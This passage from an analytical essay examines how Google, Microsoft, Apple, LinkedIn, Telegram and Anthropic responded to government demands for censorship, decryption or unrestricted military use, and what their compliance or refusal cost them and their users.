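These figures come from two reports by the news agency AFP, *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011). Google had held 35.6 percent at the end of 2009, according to CIO's *Google search share falls again in China* (2010), so it lost almost half its share in a year. A rival firm, iResearch, counted searches and put Google's 2009 share at only 18.9 percent, down 1.8 points from the year before, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (2010). By that measure, at least, Google was already losing some ground before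 it refused.

The Chinese search market was also growing very fast. Analysys valued it at 3.85 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2010, nearly double the figure a year earlier. If its percentages are shares of revenue, Google earned roughly 700 million yuan in the last quarter of 2009 and 755 million in the last quarter of 2010. At first, then, Google kept its existing income after refusing to censor but missed out on the market's growth. The long-run loss was much larger. Testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee estimated that Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019, though any such figure depends on a guess about how well Google would have competed with Baidu.

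Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Project Dragonfly, a search app for China that would have left out blocked websites and returned nothing for some queries. A prototype reportedly tied each search to the user's phone number. The plan drew widespread criticism inside and outside the company, as Cox noted in *Vice*. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Google never agreed terms with Beijing, so nobody knows what it would have had to accept. But the 2018 prototype was considerably more intrusive than Google's 2006 Chinese service, which the company had kept free of personal data.

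### What the block cost people in China

Most of the harm fell on people other than Google. In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) studied inventors in China who applied for American patents. They compared changes in these inventors' work after China blocked Google in June 2014 with changes in similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where Google still worked. After the block, the inventors in China drew on ideas closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000, relative to the others. The effect was stronger in fields close to science and weaker for inventors with many collaborators, who could ask people instead. This pattern is consistent with the loss of the search engine causing the decline.

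In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues found a large and lasting drop in innovation among Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The drop was larger in industries dominated by foreign technology and for firms with few other sources of foreign information.

*Information accessibility and knowledge creation* reports the largest effects. It compares economists at mainland universities with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan between 2007 and 2017. After Google's withdrawal, the mainland economists' published output fell by about 28 percent relative to the comparison group, and citations to their work fell by 30 percent. The drop in output was about 20 percent for mainland economists with foreign co-authors and 39.5 percent for the most cited quarter.

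The direction of the economists' result is more convincing than its size. Their study treats 2010 as the year China lost Google, but Google still had about a fifth of the search market at the end of that year. Zheng and Wang treat the block of June 2014 as the decisive event, and the economics study covers both dates. Some of the 28 percent may come from other changes in Chinese universities. Three studies of different groups found the same direction of effect. In a *Nature* survey shortly before the withdrawal, more than 80 percent of almost 800 Chinese researchers said they used Google to find academic papers.

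By contrast, Chinese internet companies gained from the controls. In *An Autocrat's Dilemma*, a Technology Policy Institute interview, the researcher Meicen Sun describes a trade-off in which internet control raised domestic business profits but lowered research quality. This helps explain why refusal went worse for Google than it had for American encryption firms in the 1990s. Washington's export limits hurt American companies, which lobbied against them, while China's block on Google helped Baidu. The inventors and economists harmed by the block had no comparable lobby.

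### Demand for uncensored information

How much Chinese users lose from censorship itself depends partly on whether they want the content that censors remove. In a 2005 survey by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 71.2 percent of internet users said they had never used a proxy server, a common way around the firewall, and only about 3 percent used one often or frequently. Yet only 12 percent thought that controlling political content was a good idea. Respondents may have been reluctant to tell a state institution about their proxy use or their views on political censorship.

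Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested demand for uncensored information. Between 2015 and 2017 they gave a random subset of 1,400 university students in Beijing free tools to reach the uncensored internet. Free access alone did not lead students to look for politically sensitive information. Some students also took quizzes with small rewards that encouraged them to read foreign news, and they kept reading it after the rewards stopped. According to a summary by Lantern, 23 percent of the newly exposed students went on to pay $4.50 a month for access. The American Economic Association reports that these students became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and that more of them planned to leave China. All the participants were students in the capital and may not be typical of Chinese users.

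The experiment partly supports both sides of Google's internal debate. If few people search for forbidden subjects, a censored Google harms few of its users directly, while a complete block deprives everybody of help with chemistry, medicine and travel. But the students wanted the blocked information only after someone showed them what they were missing. Google's notice on censored pages gave users a small hint that something was missing, and that notice disappeared along with Google.cn.

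### Microsoft stayed

Microsoft's Bing is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened to Google if it had kept censoring. Bing is the only major foreign search engine still available in China, so staying did preserve access. It is harder to tell whether its censorship remained milder than that of Chinese companies.

Criticism at home had already led Microsoft to censor less. On 30 December 2005 it deleted the blog of Zhao Jing, an outspoken journalist who wrote as Michael Anti, after Chinese authorities asked a Shanghai affiliate to have it removed. Some Chinese bloggers defended the company, and one argued that sacrificing Zhao had saved the service for everyone else. After an outcry in the United States, Microsoft promised to remove blogs only if it received a legally binding notice or they broke its own rules, to block them only in the country that asked, and to tell users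 why. Relatives of two detained activists then wrote about the cases on Microsoft's service, and their blogs stayed up, although other bloggers still reported deletions.

In 2023, Citizen Lab found that Bing censored political searches in China more heavily than Baidu did. To tell a censored search from one with no matches, the researchers paired each test phrase with a word that always returns results. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the phrase. If the results then vanished or came only from approved sites, the phrase had triggered a censorship rule. They found more than 60,000 such rules across eight platforms, of which only Bing was not Chinese.

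Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's were broader. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for Xi Jinping's surname. Bing had one, which restricted every search that included the character, even a search for an actress named Xi Xue. For restricted searches, Bing showed results only from a list of 92 websites, nearly all of them state-approved news outlets, while the longer of Baidu's two main lists had 301. By the researchers' count of the web pages each rule would affect, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu in total, but more on political and religious subjects. In 2024, Rest of World reported that Bing's translation service was also stricter than its Chinese competitors and refused to translate any text that mentioned Xi.

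Citizen Lab criticises the 2006 comparisons for using small, hand-picked samples, so the two sets of results can't show the exact size of the decline. Still, the claim that a foreign company's presence keeps censorship milder was plausible for Google and MSN in 2006 but is wrong for Bing's political results in 2023. The likeliest reason is that a foreign company has fewer censors and fewer political connections in Beijing, so it prefers a crude rule to the risk of a mistake. The Chinese rules also affected users abroad. In 2022 Citizen Lab found that Bing's search suggestions were partly censored for users in North America.

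### Apple, LinkedIn and the growth of demands

LinkedIn, a networking site for professionals, opened a censored Chinese version in 2014. Its chief executive, Jeff Weiner, said that the company disagreed with government censorship but that staying out would deny Chinese professionals a useful service. Google had made much the same argument in 2006. Within months LinkedIn was hiding posts about Tiananmen by members in China, even from readers in other countries. It changed that practice after complaints. Microsoft bought the company in 2016. In March 2021 LinkedIn temporarily stopped accepting new members in China, reportedly after the internet regulator reprimanded it for failing to control political content. That autumn it hid the profiles of several American journalists from Chinese users. In October it announced that it would close the Chinese site, citing a harder operating environment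 and greater compliance requirements. A replacement that offered only job listings, with no way to post, closed in August 2023.

Apple had far more at stake, because China accounted for about a fifth of its sales and most of its manufacturing. In July 2017 it removed apps for virtual private networks, or VPNs, from its Chinese store. These apps get past the firewall through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. China had begun requiring VPN providers to hold a licence, and Apple later told US senators that it had removed 674 of the apps that year. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said he would rather not have done so but that "we follow the law wherever we do business".

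In February 2018, after a law required companies to store Chinese customers' data in China, Apple moved those customers' iCloud data to a host owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Apple said that it kept control of the encryption keys. In 2021 a *New York Times* investigation reported that the keys were in the Chinese data centres and that state employees managed the computers. It also reported that Apple gave the Chinese authorities no contents of iCloud accounts in the three years before the law took effect, and supplied contents in nine cases in the three years after.

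In October 2019 Apple removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to follow police movements, after criticism in Chinese state media. In August 2023 it removed about a hundred AI apps shortly before China's rules on AI models took effect, and in April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads on the regulator's orders. In November 2022 Apple put a ten-minute limit on receiving files from strangers through AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones. The limit at first applied only to iPhones sold in China, where protesters had been using AirDrop to share leaflets. Apple described the limit as a measure against spam and extended it worldwide the next month.

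Complying clearly did not stop the demands on Apple and LinkedIn from growing, but it is less clear that it caused the growth. Citizen Lab's review of official clean-up campaigns found that they concentrated on pornography in 2013 and had spread by 2022 to political rumours, "historical nihilism" and fortune-telling. Chinese companies faced the same expansion, so much of the growth would have happened whatever Apple and LinkedIn did. In the notation of the first section, q was close to 1 in China, and the companies that complied mostly gained permission to stay.

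Apple's control over iPhone apps made each new demand easy to meet. Android users can install apps from many stores or directly from a website, but iPhone users in China depend on Apple's store. When Apple removes a VPN app from its Chinese store, most of them have no easy way to get it elsewhere. Apple built that control for commercial and security reasons, long before Chinese officials asked it to remove anything.

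## Telegram's refusal and Russia's blocking

In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, a foreign messaging service that had refused to help Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) decrypt its users' messages. The attempt was similar to China's blocking of Google, but Russia lacked China's equipment.

Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, also founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. He lost his stake in it in 2014 after a similar dispute, in which he refused to give the FSB information on political activists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

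### Six phone numbers

A 2016 Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of messages in Russia for six months, and records of who had contacted whom for a year. Services also had to give the FSB whatever it needed to decrypt the messages. These duties applied to companies on a public register kept by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, which added Telegram on 28 June 2017.

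Two weeks later the FSB ordered Telegram to supply the keys for six phone numbers whose owners it suspected of terrorism. The order reached the company on 21 July, two days after its deadline, according to the statement of facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Telegram Messenger LLP and Telegram Messenger Inc. v. Russia* (2020). The order cited six court decisions that the FSB never produced. Journalists later found that two of the numbers belonged to suspects in the St Petersburg metro bombing of April 2017.

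In Telegram's "secret" chats, only the two phones hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. Ordinary chats are encrypted between each phone and Telegram's servers, and the company can decrypt them. According to the same court's judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), Telegram said that the six users had turned on secret chats and that it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone. Durov said publicly that the six numbers had either never had Telegram accounts or had lost them through inactivity, which is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation.

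Neither explanation covered ordinary chats, for which Telegram had the keys and chose to withhold them. It objected that the order demanded technical data that could expose people other than the six, and did not let the company hand over only the messages. Lavabit's owner had made much the same complaint about his keys. Durov said that a request for information about a few terrorists would have been constitutional, but that the FSB wanted universal keys. Telegram's refusal was principled resistance, because the company knew it might lose the Russian market and refused anyway.

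In October 2017 a Moscow court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, then about €11,700. Telegram's lawyers asked the appeal court to obtain the six court decisions and to question the FSB officer who had signed the order, but the court declined. In March 2018 Telegram lost a separate case at the Supreme Court, and Roskomnadzor gave it 15 days to comply. According to The Moscow Times (2018), an FSB representative argued that messages in such apps were not private correspondence, so the FSB would not need a court order to read them.

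On 10 April, Roskomnadzor asked a court to block Telegram. Telegram's lawyers learned of the application a day later, and the court granted it on 13 April after a hearing of about 20 minutes. Durov had told the lawyers not to attend because he thought the verdict was already decided. The law required a final court order before a block, but the judge let the block take effect before Telegram could appeal.

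### Twenty million addresses

Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and Roskomnadzor blocked services mainly by making Russian operators refuse connections to the addresses on its list. Telegram rented servers from large cloud companies, which share a pool of addresses among many customers. Whenever Roskomnadzor blocked one address, Telegram moved to another. Roskomnadzor then began blocking whole ranges of addresses, and within a week it had blocked about 20 million, including many belonging to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, DigitalOcean and Hetzner.

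Online shops, banking sites and a Mastercard payment check stopped working for some Russian customers because they used the same cloud companies as Telegram. TamTam, a rival messenger owned by the Russian company Mail.ru, also stopped working for some users. Telegram itself remained available to most people, some of whom turned to VPNs. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores. More than 12,000 people joined a protest in Moscow.

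Legal Dialogue puts Telegram's Russian audience at 6 to 10 million in June 2017, before the dispute. When the block began, Durov said Russia had about 7 percent of the app's users, or some 14 million of 200 million. In May 2020 he counted at least 30 million Russians among 400 million users. If his figures are right, Telegram grew about as fast in Russia as elsewhere during the ban.

The block was much less targeted than the FSB's order, since it affected every Russian user of Telegram and many people who had never used it. It was no better at giving people notice or a chance for review. The order was worse for security, because handing over the keys could have exposed ordinary users' messages to the FSB and to anyone who stole the keys, while the block left Telegram's encryption intact. The block was also easy to undo, whereas copied keys could not be taken back.

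### Why the regulator gave up

On 18 June 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the ban, saying it approved of Durov's willingness to act against terrorism and extremism. Earlier that month Durov had said that Telegram had become better at removing extremist propaganda without giving up its users' privacy. Roskomnadzor did not mention encryption keys in its announcement, and the 2018 court order stayed in force.

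The concession looks like a way for officials to end a ban that had already failed. That April, the government had begun publishing COVID-19 information on Telegram, and two members of parliament had proposed legalising the app. Roskomnadzor had also been under a new head since March.

Telegram later made some concessions. During the parliamentary election of September 2021, it suspended a chatbot that allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny used to recommend candidates. Durov said he was respecting Russia's rule against campaigning on voting days. Apple and Google removed the same campaign's app, reportedly after threats to prosecute their Russian staff.

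Telegram did not pursue its case at the European Court of Human Rights either. It stopped answering the court's letters in 2022, and the judges closed the file in April 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). The court's ruling against compulsory decryption came from a complaint by a Telegram user, Anton Podchasov. Russia had already left the European human rights convention when the court ruled, so the ruling gave Russian users little protection.

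### Filtering inside the networks

The 2018 block failed partly because many operators and regions lacked equipment for deep packet inspection, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Blocking an address stops all traffic to it, including traffic for other services that share the address. Deep packet inspection examines traffic for patterns typical of one service, so an operator can stop or slow that service wherever its servers are.

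President Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law in May 2019, and it took effect that November. The law required operators to install filtering equipment that the state supplied and Roskomnadzor controlled remotely. In 2018 the regulator had sent lists to operators and relied on them to do the blocking, but with the new equipment it could filter traffic itself.

Its first well-known target was Twitter. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor slowed the site on all mobile connections and half of fixed ones, saying that Twitter had failed to delete more than 3,000 posts about drugs, child pornography and suicide. The filter searched for "t.co", the address of Twitter's link-shortening service, and at first also slowed sites whose names contained those characters, such as microsoft.com and reddit.com. This mistake was much smaller than blocking 20 million addresses. Twitter deleted most of the posts,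 and in May the regulator ended the slowdown on fixed lines.

### Telegram, WhatsApp and Max

In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice and video calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, citing fraud. From September, phones sold in Russia had to come with Max, the state's chosen national messenger. VK, which runs Durov's old network, develops Max. In July 2026 the main mobile carriers stopped charging for the data that Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

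Roskomnadzor began slowing all of Telegram on 10 February 2026. It wanted the company to put servers in Russia, protect personal data and build mechanisms against extremism and terrorism, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site. These demands were much broader than the FSB's request about six phone numbers. Meduza also reported that on 10 April, 95 percent of connection tests collected by the measurement project OONI showed signs of blocking. By then, WhatsApp was blocked too.

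The new filters still disrupted other services. In early April, card payments failed across much of the country, and the Moscow metro let passengers in free. Durov blamed the government's attempt to block VPNs, according to Reuters' *Telegram's Durov Hails Russian Resistance Against Moscow's VPN Blocks* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but TechSpot (2026) noted that unnamed industry sources had also told Bloomberg the VPN crackdown might have been the cause.

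The 2026 block has reduced Telegram's use more than the 2018 block did, though the size of the drop depends on the measure. Telegram's daily reach in Russia fell by half between January and May, according to BFM.ru (2026), a Russian business news site. But its monthly users on Android phones rose from 91 million in September 2025 to 114 million a year later, according to figures from the analytics firm Digital Budget published by CNews (2026). WhatsApp's fell from 82 million to 57.9 million over the same period.

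Both trends could be real, since a person who turns on a VPN once a week still counts as a monthly user. But the 114 million figure covers only Android and is already more than three-quarters of Russia's population, so it probably includes some people twice. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to use WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's site refuses VPN users, and keeps a second phone for messages from clients.

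In July 2026 Russia charged Durov with aiding terrorism and sought his arrest, as CBS News' *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism, seeks his arrest* reports. On 31 July, RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reported that the authorities had formally listed him as a terrorist and extremist, weeks before parliamentary elections. As of late 2026, Telegram and WhatsApp remain blocked, though tens of millions of Russians still use them.

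### What the failed block caused

Telegram's refusal could be seen as a victory, because the company kept its keys and its users, or as the reason Russia built a blocking system that now works much better. The timing gives the second view some support. In August 2018, four months after the failed block began, Roskomnadzor and the FSB started testing equipment that could block individual services more precisely. Members of parliament introduced the sovereign internet bill that December.

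But the state had been tightening its control of the internet for years. It had kept a national list of banned sites since 2012. A 2014 law required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and the state blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not doing so. The bill's sponsors justified it with the American cyber strategy of September 2018, which they called aggressive, and they wanted Russian networks to keep running if foreign powers cut them off. Officials had discussed that possibility since at least 2014. The official reason may have been a pretext, but the bill also covered traffic routing and a national system for looking up internet addresses, neither of which was needed to block a messenger.

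The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of Russia's motives. Within three weeks of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram but left Telegram alone, although only Telegram had defeated the regulator's attempt to block it. A government intent on punishing Telegram for its 2018 refusal is unlikely to have spared it. Officials, state media and pro-war bloggers were using Telegram heavily, which probably protected it more than any concession Durov had made.

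By 2026 Russia was restricting far more than the services that had defied a demand. The authorities were cutting off mobile internet for long periods, and even pro-war reporters and regional governors complained, according to The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026). The authorities were also planning tighter licensing rules for telecoms operators, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). These measures fit a wartime state that wants to control its whole network and move its population onto Max.

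So the failed block probably led officials to introduce the filtering equipment sooner, perhaps by a year or two, and showed them what the equipment had to do, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea. Purchasing records from before April 2018, or minutes of the meetings where officials drafted the bill, would show how much the failure changed. As far as is publicly known, Telegram's users went almost eight years between the first block and the second without the FSB having the keys.

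### Whether compliance spared anyone

If companies that complied with Russia's rules stayed available, q, the chance of an imposed control after accommodation, was low and Telegram paid heavily for refusing. If Russia eventually blocked them too, refusing cost Telegram little extra. Some well-known cases point to the second conclusion, with exceptions:

| Company or service | What it did for the authorities | What followed |
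|---|---|---|
| WeChat | Supplied its details for the register in May 2017, after Russia blocked it | Russia unblocked it within about a week |
| Kaspersky's VPN | Agreed in 2019 to apply the state's list of banned sites, alone among ten VPN services asked | Kaspersky withdrew it from Russia in late 2022 |
| Twitter | Deleted most of the disputed posts in 2021 | Russia eased the slowdown, then blocked the site in March 2022 |
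| Viber | Moved some Russian users' data to Russia in 2015 | Russia blocked it in December 2024 |
| Apple | Removed VPN apps from its Russian store in 2024 | Russia blocked its FaceTime calls in December 2025 |

Five famous cases can't give a rate. A proper test would start from Roskomnadzor's register and the services it threatened, including obscure ones. For each, a researcher would record the date and content of the demand, what the company did, and the date of any block, using OONI's measurements because officials do not always announce restrictions. The researcher would compare the companies that complied to those of similar size and nationality that ignored the same demand. Companies that never registered would be an easy place to start. Russia blocked BlackBerry Messenger, Imo, Line, Vchat and Zello in 2017 for not registering, according to a submission to the UN human rights office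 published by CCLA (2021), a Canadian civil-liberties group.

But registration is a poor measure of compliance. Telegram was on the register when it refused the FSB, and Russian law generally stops companies from disclosing what they hand over. Public court fines would help identify companies that refused. The comparison should treat the years before and after February 2022 separately, because a company might have complied successfully for years and then lost its place because of the war.

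Since 2025, any popular foreign messenger has also competed with Max. In July 2026, South Korea's KakaoTalk and Turkey's BiP, which Russians had turned to after the limits on Telegram, began to fail. InternetUA (2026) reported a Ukrainian government agency's view that Russia was now blocking services even from friendly or neutral countries. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the Russian authorities gave no explanation. If the agency is right, a messenger could comply fully and still be blocked for attracting too many users.

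The Russian companies VKontakte, Mail.ru and Yandex fared better. They had long cooperated with the authorities, and Russia never blocked them. Much of the harm from this cooperation fell on their users, as it had with Yahoo in China. Russian prosecutors have charged many people over what they posted on VKontakte.

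## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms

In late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits on how the military could use Claude. The state-demanded control was therefore an access arrangement, whereas in most of the earlier disputes a government wanted a company to add something to its product or hand something over. Anthropic kept two of the limits. In response, the government gave the company a label it had never publicly applied to an American one.

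### Two clauses in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

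Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company could not see what the Department typed into Claude. Once a model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off.

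At first the Department did not treat these clauses as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department said Anthropic must replace its restrictions with a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two clauses.

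Anthropic had a different reason for each clause. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model can process far more of them than human analysts could. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might resolve the objection to weapons use, but the objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed. Keeping the clauses was principled resistance, since Anthropic thought the uses were harmful and the Department had told it the consequences of refusing.

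### From the January memorandum to the designations

From 4 December 2025 Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering the Department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract through which it buys AI services. One of the memorandum's headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism".

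The Department also came to distrust the company. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael later wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had confirmed to the Department before the government acted that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

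On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies the military needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

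Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

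The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and designated it under two laws. That morning Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the memorandum justifying the designations, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party".

### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Department's classified systems. It accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, which lets the Department use the models for all lawful purposes. The contract language OpenAI published also covered the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute. The Department would not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy requires human control, and it would follow existing surveillance law when handling Americans' private information.

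Critics objected that these clauses mostly repeated rules the Department already had to follow and could change. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides then added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could use its models only after a further change to the contract.

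OpenAI would also keep some technical control by running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety filters, and involving employees with security clearances. Its promises were weaker than Anthropic's, but it had some ability to notice or stop a breach, whereas Anthropic had no way to enforce its promises. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won his customer, but the weapons clause does leave the decision to the Department's own rules.

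Nobody outside the talks knows whether Anthropic could have had the same terms as OpenAI. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a compromise was within reach, and Altman said he had asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. If Anthropic could have had those terms, its refusal gained it little more than stricter wording. But OpenAI probably benefited from negotiating while the Department was publicly fighting with Anthropic over the same two subjects and needed a replacement for Claude.

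### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own process for legal challenges. The 2018 act requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
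|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may, among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation, two to one, on 25 September 2026 |

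In March, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found first that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern. The government first threatened a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute.

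Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving no notice of its reasons before acting, although it had not shown that the matter was urgent. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Given notice, the company could easily have explained that it had no such access. The government later dropped this argument and relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

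Lin held that Congress was concerned in section 3252 with covert sabotage, not with a company openly insisting on contract terms. The law also requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is available and to tell Congress which ones he considered, but Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

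The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

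The majority excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since seen the evidence, responded to it and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also found no retaliation, reasoning that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, including "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress never meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

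The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting and tied it to the contract terms, which is some evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view. His public post, two months into the press coverage, was mostly about Anthropic's attitude, which is some evidence for Lin's.

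The majority's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad to explain why the Secretary chose Anthropic. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, including OpenAI, which also kept its own filters. If motive is irrelevant, all of them pose the risk the court described, and the Secretary can decide which to exclude.

Neither ruling is final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request,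 because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The Department's central argument is about who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

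This argument has some force, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but cannot remove Amodei. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at the 4 December meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, this was a bad offer, because a commander should not have to make that call. The exceptions, though, were for two uses that Anthropic thought the military should avoid altogether.

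The argument supports buying from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, so it did not have to accept his terms. Unacceptable terms are much weaker grounds for concluding that a supplier may sabotage the Department, particularly when the Department was threatening in the same meeting to force the company to keep supplying it. A department that feared tampering would have had little reason to compel deliveries, although the threats are not strictly contradictory, because a product can be essential while its maker is untrustworthy.

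Anthropic's supporters, including EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities, saw the sanctions as punishment for speaking out. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people working in AI wrote that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. If the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, the threat to contractors is narrower but still severe, because refusing a contract term can be enough to bring sanctions.

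Another argument for Anthropic is that giving way would have invited the same demand of every developer. The timing weakens this argument, because Hegseth had already made the demand of every supplier on 9 January, seven weeks before Anthropic's deadline, and said that others had not objected. Anthropic could at most have shown its rivals that refusing was possible, and the sanctions then showed them the consequences. Henderson's warning about the next contractor is a stronger version of the argument, because it concerns the court's precedent and would apply to future demands.

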